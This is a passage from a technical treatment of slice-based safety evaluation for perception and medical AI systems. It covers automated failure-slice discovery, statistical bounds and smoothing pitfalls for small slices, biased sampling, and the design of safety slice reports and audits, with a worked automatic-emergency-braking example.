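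The method works for software because many faults depend on only one or two settings, and the program usually fails every time those settings occur together. A detector may fail only some of the time. If it misses 40% of people in reflective clothing at night, it has a 60% chance of passing one test of that pair and a 36% chance of passing two independent tests. Testing a pair once can therefore expose a failure, but a pass is only weak evidence of the failure rate.

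An engineer could run each of the 32 tests 100 times in a simulator, with small random changes. This would give every pair 200 results from only 3,200 runs. However, all 200 results for reflective clothing at night on an unlit road would come from variations on two scenes. One might show an adult in rain at 30 metres, and the other a child in fog at 10 metres. The average miss rate in these two scenes could be far from the miss rate across all the scenes the car might encounter.

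Failures that occur only when three conditions are combined are also easy to miss. The eight factors have 3,584 three-way combinations of levels. A set of 32 tests can cover at most half of them, and covering them all would take at least 64. When a test does fail, any of its 28 pairs of levels could be responsible, so the engineer has to change one factor at a time to find the cause.

Combinatorial testing is therefore a good way to look for problems on a test track or in a simulator, where engineers can arrange the conditions. It is much less useful for recorded drives, which may not contain the required combinations.

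### Letting a program propose the slices

The search methods described so far need someone to define the factors. Recent programs are designed to find the factors too, by looking for patterns in a model's errors.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe such a program from Apple for systems that detect objects in images:

1. A language model lists conditions that might make the task hard, such as a bicycle lying on the ground.
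2. The program also describes a sample of images and looks for recurring conditions that the language model didn't list.
3. A model that can interpret images scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each description.
4. The program keeps a description if errors become more common as the score rises.

The third step avoids some of the trouble with fixed levels, because it can distinguish a slightly hidden bicycle from one that is almost entirely hidden. The descriptions can also express relationships that a list of tags would lose. For example, "a bicycle partially occluded by a person" is more specific than the tags "bicycle" and "occluded".

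Zhang and colleagues tested the program on over 12,000 images, in which three experts had defined 21 kinds of detection failure. For each kind, the researchers looked at the ten objects the program ranked as the best examples. On average, 73% were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method, HiBug2, which combines tags.

The difference in the number of slices may matter more to an engineer who has to read them. HiBug2 proposed 3,666: 183 single tags, 713 pairs and 2,770 triples. About 36% were related to a known failure, and together the slices covered 71% of the known failures. The newer program proposed only 102, of which 74% were related to a known failure, and together they covered 90% of the known failures.

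Most of the method's success came from general knowledge about what makes detection difficult. Descriptions from the language model's list scored 62% on their own, while those drawn from the images scored 21%. Together they scored 73%, so the images did help. The list's score is encouraging for safety engineers, who already write down reasons why a detector might fail.

The program also helped the researchers improve a detector. When they retrained it with extra emphasis on bicycles partly hidden by people, its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Retraining on all the bicycle images without that emphasis raised it only to 28.6.

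The test was easier than real use, though, because the researchers replaced the detectors' predictions with correct answers wherever an error didn't belong to one of the defined kinds. An engineer would have to sort through those other errors too. The researchers also acknowledge that a program can't reliably find a failure that is rare in the data. For example, the program couldn't reach a conclusion about cars severely hidden by trees because there were too few of them.

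Some programs find far more failures than anyone can review. *FailureAtlas* (2025) searches for failures in text-to-image generators. It starts with simple prompts, adds concepts one at a time, and stops adding to a prompt once the generator fails on it, so that it reports the smallest combination of concepts that causes the failure. It found 247,430 failing combinations for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Reviewing them at one minute each would take one person about two years of full-time work.

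The number of failures is also a poor measure of quality. SDXL Turbo, a more robust generator, had 439,942 failing combinations because it succeeded on more of the simple prompts, which allowed the search to go further. A manufacturer that reports more failing slices than its competitor may simply have searched more thoroughly.

Engineers therefore need a way to rank the slices a program finds. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, propose one for models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use these to reach a diagnosis. Their program works out which concepts contribute most to the model's errors, then groups the errors in which those concepts follow a similar pattern. Because some groups are only noise, it ranks them by

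size factor × average of consistency and compactness

Consistency is high when the model makes the same mistake throughout the group, and compactness is high when the cases resemble one another. The size factor lowers the score of very small groups.

This is a reasonable order for someone who wants to improve a model, but it doesn't account for harm. A small group of missed melanomas could rank below a large group of harmless confusions. The program also groups only the errors, so an engineer has to go back to all the cases to find how often the model fails in each slice. The program works only on models with a layer of named concepts, which many existing detectors lack.

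### Which combinations can engineers leave out?

Safety engineers can often remove combinations before testing, because they know what the vehicle does and how accidents happen. Suppose the vehicle is a shuttle bus that can't exceed 40 km/h and doesn't run in snow. Only two of the four speeds and three of the four kinds of weather then apply, which cuts the 65,536 cells to 24,576.

If the shuttle can stop within 30 metres even on a wet road, missing someone more than 40 metres away does no harm as long as it detects them when they are closer, which other cells test. Leaving out the two longer distances halves the number of remaining cells to 12,288. Low sun can't shine directly into the camera through dense fog, so removing that combination leaves 11,264.

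The engineer has removed 83% of the cells. There are still too many to test individually, but the engineer can apply the other methods to those that remain. An assessor can check each reason for removing cells, for example by trying to drive the shuttle in snow. The engineer should record these reasons because they can stop being true. If an update let the shuttle travel at 60 km/h, the number of cells would more than double, since it would need to detect people at up to 60 metres.

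Rarity alone is not a good enough reason to leave out a combination or relax a limit.

This kind of pruning is much harder to justify for groups of people. Every combination of race, sex and age is possible, and an auditor can't assume that a wrongful rejection is harmless to older Asian women. Physical facts about braking distances apply to everyone, but no comparable fact rules out discrimination against one combination of people. Auditors may have to leave out a group because they have too little data, as New York's rule allows, but that omission gives no reason to think the system treats the group well.

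## How far can results for small slices be trusted?

Combining conditions soon produces very small slices. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, eight contain fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often leave out such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, which can hide a failure in any of them.

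Many failures in a small slice are a good reason to investigate, but seeing only a few is weak evidence that the slice is safe. Smoothing, which uses data from other slices to improve the estimate for a small one, usually makes estimates more accurate, but it can also make a dangerous slice look acceptable.

### How bad does the worst slice look by chance?

Suppose a detector's true miss rate for pedestrians is 5% in each of 50 slices, and an engineer tests it on 100 pedestrians from each. By chance alone, the worst slice will typically show a miss rate of about 10% and the best about 1%. One slice would then look ten times as dangerous as another, although the detector performs identically in both. With 1,000 pedestrians per slice, the worst rate would typically be about 6.6%.

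The engineer might respond by retraining the detector on more images from the worst slice and testing it on new ones. The miss rate would probably drop back to about 5% even if the retraining had done nothing, so the engineer could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the detector.

When slices differ in size, the small ones tend to appear at both the top and bottom of a ranking. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) made this point about hospitals in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, after a newspaper named the hospitals with the highest and lowest death rates in England. They reanalysed the figures for 152 hospital trusts and found that rates varied more among the small trusts, as would be expected by chance.

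Real safety results can be just as uncertain. The 63% miss rate for children at night in *Bias Behind the Wheel* is based on about 71 children, so each detector's rate has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way.

Even that margin assumes that the cases are independent, which images from a moving car rarely are. If 100 images show ten people ten times each, the detector may find a person in all ten images or miss them in all ten. The slice could then be little more informative than ten separate cases. SMIRK's roughly 67,600 test images of an adult man all showed the same simulated figure. Engineers should therefore give more weight to how many different people and encounters a slice contains than to how many images.

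### Why do gaps between groups look too large?

Chance also inflates the measures that auditors use to summarise differences between groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six of them, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the ratio between them, and the variance across groups. In simulations, all six overestimated the true differences.

This happens because luck raises some groups' results and lowers others', which spreads them out. The good and bad luck don't cancel, since a measure of spread counts deviations in both directions. For the variance, the size of the error is easy to calculate:

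average observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In one simulation, a model's true accuracy was 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The sampling variance was 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, and its square root is about 5.7 percentage points, so sampling error alone typically made a group's measured accuracy differ from the average by that much. The error grows as the groups get smaller, so a model tested on the same people may look more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age groups, even if its true performance varies equally in both.

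An auditor can correct the variance by subtracting the average sampling variance, but estimating the uncertainty of the corrected figure is harder. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing data to see how much a result varies. Each resample adds more sampling error to the error already in the data. When Lum and colleagues ignored this added error in the simulation with equal groups, none of their 1,000 intervals contained the true variance, although 95% should have. When they subtracted both errors, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

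They also tested a model that predicts from census records who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without the corrections, the share of high earners the model found seemed to differ clearly by race and by age, but with them the data were consistent with no difference. One age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, about 15 people.

An exaggerated gap is less of a problem for a safety assessor who judges each slice against its own limit. It might prompt an unnecessary redesign, but it won't get a dangerous slice approved. The corrected variance is riskier to rely on. If one of the 100 groups had a true accuracy of 60% instead of 80%, that group would add only 0.0004 to the variance, an eighth of what chance adds. An assessor could conclude that the groups hardly differ and overlook the one the system serves badly.

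### Bounds that hold for every slice at once

To check a slice against a limit, an assessor needs to know how high the slice's true miss rate could plausibly be. The 95% upper bound is the highest true miss rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. For example, if a detector finds all 59 pedestrians in a slice, the bound is just under 5%.

Each such bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. Across 50 independent slices, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of slices, leaving 0.1% for each. An engineer would then have to test 135 pedestrians per slice instead of 59, with no misses, to show that all 50 miss rates are below 5%.

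Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to calculate bounds for many groups together. Applied to miss rates, their method works roughly like this:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats.
2. For each slice, calculate how far its miss rate in the new set falls below its rate in the original. Scale the difference by the size of the slice so that tiny slices don't swamp the rest.
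3. Keep only the largest of these scaled differences.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of the largest differences stay below.
5. Convert that value into a margin for each slice, and add it to the slice's miss rate.

The method accounts for overlap between slices. The slices for night and for rain both include rainy nights, so chance tends to shift their results in the same direction. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this and can give needlessly wide margins of error.

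Small slices still get wide margins. In the version that Cherian and Candès consider most practical, the auditor chooses a minimum share of the data, which is 1% in their examples. Below that share, halving a slice quadruples its margin. Many dangerous conditions make up less than 1% of ordinary driving, so engineers would have to collect extra cases to get a useful bound.

The guarantee is also exact only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds that should all have held 90% of the time did so 81% of the time with 200 cases and 88% with 1,600. With 200 cases, the chance that at least one bound was wrong was therefore 19%, almost twice the stated 10%, though Cherian and Candès call such shortfalls minimal. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a similar problem in pass-or-fail tests. With 15 cases, a bootstrap method based on the largest deviation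 produced intervals that all contained the true values only 78% of the time, against a target of 95%. Bonferroni intervals did so 99% of the time, so this cruder correction is probably the better choice for very small slices.

Cherian and Candès set a stricter standard for certifying that a group is well served than for flagging a possible problem. They limit the chance that even one certificate is wrong, but for flags they limit only the expected share that are false, since a false flag does less harm. They tested flagging on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average and allowed about one flag in ten to be wrong. The method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Safety engineers could adopt this distinction between certifying and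 flagging unchanged, because an unnecessary investigation does much less harm than a false claim of safety.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a small slice easier or harder to approve, depending on what the evaluator has to prove. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group of patients with everyone else and applies a Bonferroni correction, which reduces false alarms but makes it harder to show that a small group is badly served. Applying the correction to upper bounds on failure rates instead makes it harder to show that a slice is safe. A slice with too little data would then fail until someone tested it further, which is the right default for safety.

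### What smoothing adds

The standard method of smoothing comes from official statistics. Fay and Herriot introduced it in 1979 to estimate incomes in American places with fewer than 1,000 people, and the Census Bureau adopted it, according to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012). A survey might reach only a handful of people in each place, but the other places give some idea of what income to expect there. For a miss rate, the formula is

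smoothed rate = γ × the slice's own rate + (1 − γ) × the rate predicted from other slices

where

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the slices' true rates around the predicted ones. It is large if the slices differ in ways the prediction doesn't capture. The sampling variance, d, measures how much a slice's own rate could vary by chance. For a miss rate *p* from *n* independent cases, it is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A slice with thousands of cases has a small d, so γ is close to 1 and smoothing barely changes its rate. A slice with few cases has a large d, so its rate moves most of the way to the prediction.

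Kawano and colleagues tested this approach in September 2026 on two datasets for which they already knew every result, so they could draw small samples, estimate each slice's average, and compare the estimate with the true one.

The first dataset contained answers from Microsoft's language model phi-4 to 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. The second was PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses from 1 to 100. Its 63 slices were the combinations of 21 chatbots and three types of conversation. Each of 100 repetitions used a 10% sample of each dataset, or about 27 questions and 108 ratings per slice.

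They started with each slice's own average, then added information in stages. First, they adjusted the average using predictions for every case, including those they hadn't sampled. For the benchmark, they based the predictions on how many earlier models had answered each question correctly. If the sampled questions were easier than the rest, the adjustment lowered the estimate. For PRISM, they used a language model's guess at each rating, along with details such as the length of the response. They then smoothed the adjusted averages with a version of the Fay–Herriot formula. A final variant borrowed more from closely related slices, such as other question types from the same benchmark.

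| Method | Typical error, benchmark (percentage points) | Typical error, PRISM (rating points) |
|---|---|---|
| Slice's own average | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted using predictions | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Adjusted and smoothed | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Adjusted and smoothed, borrowing more from related slices | 5.9 | 1.7 |

The best method cut the typical error by 28% on the benchmark and 39% on PRISM. In a sample analysis, smoothing also narrowed the intervals from about 15 points to 7 in the quarter of PRISM slices where the simple averages were least precise.

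Pulling every slice towards a common average accounted for little of the gain: on its own, it reduced the benchmark error only from 8.2 points to 8.0. Smoothing needs a good prediction of how each slice should differ from the others, and an engineer may not have one for a rare hazard.

Borrowing more from related slices helped on the benchmark but did not help in the best version for PRISM, so evaluators need a way to choose between methods. Kawano and colleagues score each method by fitting it to four-fifths of the sample, comparing its estimates with the remaining fifth, and correcting for the sampling error in that fifth. For the chosen method, the score was 1.07 times the true error. Without the correction, it was four times too high.

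These results don't show that smoothing is safe for the worst slice, although they are impressive as overall estimates. The errors are averages across slices, and for PRISM the average is weighted by traffic, so a large error in a rare slice barely changes it. The intervals' coverage is also an average. On the benchmark, the intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, but if the interval for one of the 34 question types were wrong every time and the others always right, the average would still be 97%.

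### How smoothing can hide a dangerous slice

Suppose a detector misses 6 of 20 pedestrians in one slice, a rate of 30%. The other slices average 5%, σ is 0.05, and the limit is 15%. Then

d = 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.0105

γ = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0105) = 0.19

smoothed rate = (0.19 × 30%) + (0.81 × 5%) = about 10%

The slice passes even though the detector missed nearly a third of the people in it. If the true miss rate were 10%, a sample of 20 would contain six or more misses only about once in 90 tries.

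The formula can hide even worse results:

| Misses in 20 cases | Slice's own rate | d | γ | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.0024 | 0.51 | 5% |
| 6 | 30% | 0.0105 | 0.19 | 9.8% |
| 12 | 60% | 0.0120 | 0.17 | 14.5% |

The detector could miss 12 of the 20 pedestrians and still pass, partly because d depends on the slice's own miss rate, and a rate near 50% has a larger sampling variance than a rate near zero. The formula therefore discounts a bad result more than a good one from the same number of cases. It treats a slice with no misses in 20 cases as perfectly measured. Kawano and colleagues had the same problem when all the sampled answers in a slice agreed, and left such slices out of their comparison.

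An engineer could instead calculate d for every slice of 20 from the average miss rate of 5%. With six misses, γ would then be 0.51 and the smoothed rate about 18%, so the slice would fail. How d is calculated can therefore determine whether the system passes, though few readers would notice the choice.

Better calculations can't remove the danger entirely, because smoothing improves the average at the expense of exceptional slices. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, show when this happens. If the prediction is simply the average of all slices, smoothing makes the expected squared error for a slice larger whenever its true rate is more than

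√(2 + d/σ²)

standard deviations (σ) from that average. In the example, this comes to about 2.5 standard deviations, or a true miss rate above roughly 17%.

Suppose the slice's true rate is 30%, and each of 49 other slices has 20 cases and a true rate of 5%. If the engineer knows the sampling variances, smoothing halves the typical error in each of the 49 slices, from about 5 percentage points to 2.5. But it doubles the error in the dangerous slice, from about 10 points to 20. The average squared error across all 50 slices still falls by more than 40%, so a study that reported only this average would make smoothing look like the better choice.

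A similar problem arose in the United States, where Medicare's Hospital Compare website used a smoothing model to estimate heart attack mortality at each hospital. Using data on 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* that the model understated the typically poorer performance of hospitals that treated few such patients. A later analysis of 377,615 patients found that the estimates were least accurate for the smallest hospitals, because the model had moved those hospitals' estimates towards the national average, according to Chicago Booth's *How Health-Insurance Subsidies Can Help Patients and Hospitals*. Patients using the website to avoid a bad hospital would therefore have got the least help in judging small hospitals, which typically performed worse.

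The unsmoothed alternative has problems too. Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, simulated hospitals of known quality to see how well each approach identified the bad ones. OR Manager (2016) gives their figures for hospitals with few cases:

| | With smoothing | Without smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality hospitals missed | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Hospitals labelled low-quality that were actually average | 5.3% | 38.9% |

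They suggest that smoothing may be the better choice if wrongly penalising an average hospital is worse than missing a bad one. That is a reasonable assumption when the result determines a hospital's pay. For a braking system, missing a dangerous slice is usually much worse than testing a safe one again, so the same figures are a reason not to smooth. But even without smoothing, the method missed about two-thirds of the bad hospitals. Because small samples often can't prove that something is bad, a safety assessor should require evidence that it is good.

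### How to use smoothed results

Engineers can still use smoothing to decide which slices to test further, as long as they also report each slice's own result. For the slice with six misses, they could report its own rate of 30%, with a 90% interval from 14% to 51%, next to the smoothed rate of 10%. Readers would then see that the smoothed rate falls below the interval from the slice's own data.

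Engineers should also smooth only among slices that are likely to fail for similar reasons. For a slice of people stepping out from behind vans, people stepping out from behind buses are a better guide than adults in full view. If similar slices averaged 25%, the smoothed rate would be about 26%, and the slice would not look safe. Silber and colleagues recommended a comparable change for hospitals when they proposed including the number of patients in the model. Engineers should choose the similar slices before they see the results, so that they can't pick the ones that make the system look best.

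Similarity is harder to judge for combined slices. Herlihy and colleagues use a regression in which an estimate for older Black women draws on results for other older people, other Black people and other women. Their model can account for effects specific to the combination, but only with enough evidence. If a detector performs well in darkness and well with reflective clothing, such a model would predict that it performs well with reflective clothing at night. With few cases of that combination, the model might smooth away the failure that the engineer created the slice to find.

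Other models explicitly allow for exceptional slices. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) assumes that most areas vary a little around the prediction and some vary much more. This lets a few extreme results stay far from the prediction without weakening the smoothing for the rest. With only 20 cases, though, an engineer would often be unable to tell which kind of slice it was.

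The decision to approve a slice should depend on an upper bound on the miss rate, calculated from that slice's own cases. For six misses in 20, the 95% upper bound is 51%, well above the 15% limit. Even one miss in 20 would give a bound of about 22%, so the slice could pass only if the detector missed nobody. A system that is actually safe could fail this test, but 20 cases can't support a stronger claim. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) similarly warns that Bayesian models, which often smooth their estimates, may be more accurate than simple rates but don't allow the same kind of statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval.

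More data is the best solution. If the detector missed 60 of 200 pedestrians instead of 6 of 20, the original formula would give a smoothed rate of about 23%, and the slice would fail with or without smoothing.

### Why hand-picked cases don't give a failure rate

More data helps only if the engineer samples it properly. Suppose a detector misses 3% of the pedestrians it meets at night. Drivers report half of the misses, and 2% of the other encounters for unrelated reasons. Out of 10,000 encounters, the engineer would receive reports of 150 misses and 194 successful detections:

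150 / (150 + 194) = 44%

Those reports are excellent for finding failures, since 344 cases contain half of all the misses. But 44% is far from the true miss rate. With ten times as many reports, the margin of error would be narrower, but the estimate would still be 44%.

Kawano and colleagues' experiment with biased samples of PRISM shows that even a slight sampling bias can distort estimates. People rated the responses they chose 81.7 points on average and the rest 54.1. Oversampling the rejected responses made the estimates wrong, even though it created a correlation of only about 0.03 between a response's rating and its inclusion in the sample.

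Adding predictions from a language model didn't solve the problem. The model scored the responses people preferred only about 5 points higher than the rest, whereas people scored them about 28 points higher. Its errors in the biased sample were therefore a poor guide to its errors elsewhere. Similarly, a program that labels driving images may not be able to correct for complaints if it can't detect what the drivers complained about.

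An engineer who knows each case's chance of selection can correct the estimate by dividing by that chance. In the example, each reported miss stands for two misses, and each of the other reports stands for 50 successful detections:

(150 / 0.5) / (150 / 0.5 + 194 / 0.02) = 300 / 10,000 = 3%

Nobody knows these chances for real complaints, and the reports don't show them. Some failures may have no chance of being reported, such as a near miss that the driver never noticed.

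Samples chosen for difficulty have the same limitation. Hüger's RISC protocol picked the 200 images with the highest risk scores out of 1,000. The other 800 had no chance of selection, so no weighting could turn the results into a failure rate for the full set.

Engineers can concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate rates. For example, they could label every night image and a random 1% of daytime images. The miss rate within each slice would need no correction. To estimate the overall rate, they would count each labeled daytime image a hundred times.

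## What should a safety slice report contain?

For each safety-relevant slice, a safety slice report gives the miss rate, the hazard that rate relates to, how the engineer chose and labelled the cases, and the limit the system had to meet. An assessor needs all of this because a miss rate is of little use on its own. Much of the report's design can come from fairness research, including two audit methods that already borrow from safety engineering.

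### Eleven choices to record

Barocas and colleagues list eleven design choices in a disaggregated evaluation and recommend documenting them so that readers can interpret the results. Five apply to safety unchanged, and the other six need at least one new field.

| Choice | In a safety slice report | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Search for failures, or support a safety claim | Nothing |
| Who evaluates | The developers, outsiders or both | Nothing |
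| When | Before release and after each change | Version tested |
| Part of the system | The detector, the whole vehicle or both | Nothing |
| Setting | Simulator, test track or public road | Nothing |
| Groups | Conditions as well as groups of people | Hazard, tagging rule, tagging error |
| Other factors | What else varies within a slice, such as speed | Nothing |
| Test data | Where the cases came from | Exposure and its source |
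| Metrics | The errors that could lead to the hazard | Severity |
| Analysis | Each slice's result, with an interval | Limit and verdict |
| Transparency | What to publish and what to withhold | Action taken |

The unchanged choices are still easy to get wrong. For example, a face recognition system can only identify faces that a separate detection program has already found, so evaluators who test it only on those faces will overlook everyone the detection program missed. Similarly, the simulated braking system SMIRK checks the camera image for a pedestrian only after its radar has picked up an object on a collision course, so the pedestrian detector's miss rates don't include anyone the radar missed.

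Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle factors other than the one being compared. Evaluators can use data that reflects real conditions, hold a factor constant, or test a range of values and report the results for each. Holding a factor constant makes a comparison cleaner, but it can hide failures. For example, testing face detection only in good light can hide failures for people with darker skin. Safety engineers should usually test the range, since the failures they look for often depend on combinations of conditions.

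Collecting new data gives evaluators the most control, but it also costs the most. Safety engineers can't ask children to step in front of a van, so for the most dangerous slices they have to use dummies, simulators or recordings. They should state which they used.

A safety slice report should give failure rates rather than success rates. NIST found that readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100%. An improvement in accuracy from 98% to 99% looks tiny, but it halves the number of people the system misses.

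### What goes wrong in practice

Teams often struggle to make these choices even with help. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed team managers, then led seven of the teams through two workshops on planning a disaggregated evaluation, held two to six weeks apart. They encouraged the teams to continue the work between workshops, but none had discussed it by the second.

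Many teams couldn't agree on what to measure. On one fraud detection project, the anti-fraud staff wanted a strict model and the business side wanted one that flagged fewer clients. The argument "came close to becoming a literal fight", and the team eventually gave in to the business side. Nobody consulted the people whose payments the model might wrongly flag.

Teams also had trouble choosing which groups to evaluate. They wanted advice from experts and from people at risk of poor service but had no process for getting it, so they suggested relying on their own experience. Privacy rules limited their access to demographic data, and several teams considered collecting it from their company's employees, who probably wouldn't resemble the users the products served worst.

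When teams had too many groups to test, they considered how severe the harm might be, but most could only guess. They also favoured groups that were easy to study or help, groups whose complaints might go viral, and important customers. One participant suggested prioritising British English speakers because the team could fix their problems quickly, although those speakers were unlikely to be the worst served.

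A safety slice report should include every slice that the hazard analysis identified, and give the reason if a slice wasn't tested. Otherwise, safety engineers could easily test only the slices for which they already have plenty of images. This requirement extends the RISC protocol's recommendation to state which slices have too little evidence.

Madaio and colleagues studied volunteers, many of whom worked on language products, so their findings are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Later research suggests the problems persist. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) surveyed AI practitioners and found that 49% cited a lack of complete and accurate demographic data as a challenge, and 54% cited a lack of clear guidelines. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) found that practitioners often can't use publicly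 available tools for measuring harms such as stereotyping, sometimes because the tools don't measure what they need.

Good measurements don't guarantee a response either. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), 17 of 19 practitioners who evaluate products built on language models had trouble turning results into action, compared with 13 who had trouble defining what to measure and ten who had trouble agreeing on the evaluation's objectives. This is a good reason to require an action for every slice. A fixed format would also help, since *EvalCards* (2025) notes that evaluation results are often scattered across several documents and presented in different ways.

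### Two audits that combine fairness and safety

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose an audit that a company carries out on its own product before release. They took its central method, failure mode and effects analysis, from safety engineering. Auditors list the ways a product could fail, then consider the causes and consequences of each. The audit has five stages:

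1. **Scoping.** Auditors review the intended use and who might be harmed.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built which part, interview them, and begin the failure analysis.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather documents such as model cards and descriptions of the datasets, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures they identified, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
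5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers, who may have to abandon the product.

Raji and colleagues apply the stages to two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and its failures mostly exclude or annoy customers. The company could release it after retraining the detector on more varied faces and making the feature opt-in. The other screens reports of child abuse. Missing a case could leave a child to be injured or killed, and a false alarm could separate a family, so the company might reasonably cancel that project.

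Auditors estimate a failure's likelihood partly from how often it occurs in adversarial testing, in which they deliberately choose inputs to cause trouble. This method is flawed because such tests help find failures but don't show how often those failures occur in ordinary use.

Raji and colleagues also ask how close to parity a product's results must be. They note that safety engineers usually define a level of tolerable risk and suggest that ethics auditors could develop similar thresholds. They acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, so outside checks are still necessary.

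*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the five stages for hospitals. Scoping covers the software's intended use and its intended effect on patients. In the mapping stage, auditors describe the software and the medical work around it, including the steps before and after it gives a result. They rank the possible failures with a risk priority number, which they use only to decide what to investigate first. That restriction is sensible, but because the number is a product of ranks, it can still put risks in the wrong order.

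The testing stage combines the failure analysis with three kinds of subgroup:

- Patient subgroups, such as age, sex and ethnicity, which studies usually record anyway.
- Subgroups specific to the task, such as a type of scanner or patients who already have a chest drain. Auditors use the failure analysis to decide which of these are worth labelling.
- Subgroups that auditors discover by looking through the errors.

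An audit of software for detecting hip fractures shows how the last kind works. Abnormal bones and joints kept appearing among the errors, so the auditors labelled every such case in the data, including those the software had judged correctly. The error rate was 50% for these cases and 2.5% overall. Without the extra labelling, the auditors would have known that abnormal bones and joints were common among the errors, but not how often the software failed on them.

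In the reflection stage, developers can retrain the model or change its threshold. A hospital can't do either, but it can add human checks, stop using the software for some patients, or withdraw it. For the hip software, the auditors proposed further monitoring and possibly excluding patients with deformed hips. Liu and colleagues warn that such exclusions could create a two-tier service. They also recommend considering "hard stop" thresholds, agreed in advance, below which a hospital immediately stops using the software. A final report records the results and decisions, and the auditors plan the next audit.

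Subgroup tests can find possible problems, which auditors should then confirm with a larger sample. An engineer who wants to claim that a slice is safe also needs a larger sample. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes subgroup results by patient, scanner and type of disease, and notes that studies may need to be large enough to measure each subgroup precisely.

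### A filled-in example

Suppose a manufacturer is testing an automatic emergency brake for delivery vans. The hazard is that the van doesn't brake for a pedestrian on a collision course. Each case is an encounter with a different person or a separately designed scene. A case counts as a miss if the detector doesn't find the person in time for braking to prevent the collision. All the numbers are invented.

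| Slice | Tagging rule | Wrongly tagged cases | Exposure per 100 million km, and source | Severity (chance that a miss is fatal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in full view, by day | Over 1.4 m tall, nothing hiding the body, sun above the horizon | 1% | 40, fleet recordings | 10% |
| Reflective clothing at night | Reflective strips or jacket, sun below the horizon | 4% | 0.5, fleet recordings | 40% |
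| Child from behind a vehicle, by day | Under 1.4 m tall, hidden until 2 seconds before impact, sun above the horizon | 2% | 2, crash records | 20% |
| Low sun | Sun under 10° high and within 20° of straight ahead | 25% | 3, routes and sun positions | 20% |

The manufacturer will tolerate at most a 0.2% chance of death per encounter. The limit on each slice's miss rate is therefore 0.2% divided by the chance that a miss in that slice is fatal. Exposure doesn't affect these limits, but the manufacturer needs it to estimate total risk. That estimate should count an encounter with an adult in low sun only once, even though it falls into two slices.

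| Slice | Missed | Miss rate (90% interval) | Limit | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in full view, by day | 8 of 1,000 | 0.8% (0.4% to 1.4%) | 2% | Met | Monitor after release |
| Reflective clothing at night | 14 of 200 | 7.0% (4.3% to 10.7%) | 0.5% | Not met | Delay release, retrain, retest on new cases |
| Child from behind a vehicle, by day | 0 of 120 | 0% (0% to 2.5%) | 1% | Not enough evidence | Test 179 more cases |
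| Low sun | 1 of 500 | 0.2% (0.01% to 0.9%) | 1% | Not enough evidence | Collect more cases with glare |

The verdict is "met" if the whole interval is within the limit and "not met" if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, it is "not enough evidence", which should also prevent approval. With many slices, the engineer would need wider intervals to keep the overall chance of a false "met" low.

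For adults in full view, the highest plausible miss rate is 1.4%, below the 2% limit, so the manufacturer can claim that the detector meets this requirement.

For reflective clothing, even the lowest plausible rate is more than eight times the limit. Testing more cases would only measure the failure more precisely, so the developers have to fix it. They should then retest on new cases, since they may have tuned the detector to the original 200.

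The detector found every child, but 120 cases can't rule out a miss rate of 2.5%. The engineer needs 299 cases without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%, which means another 179. They should also decide in advance what to do if the detector misses one. With one miss, 473 cases would give an upper bound of 1%, but extending the test to 473 cases after a miss would raise the probability of passing a detector whose true miss rate is exactly 1% from 5% to almost 8%.

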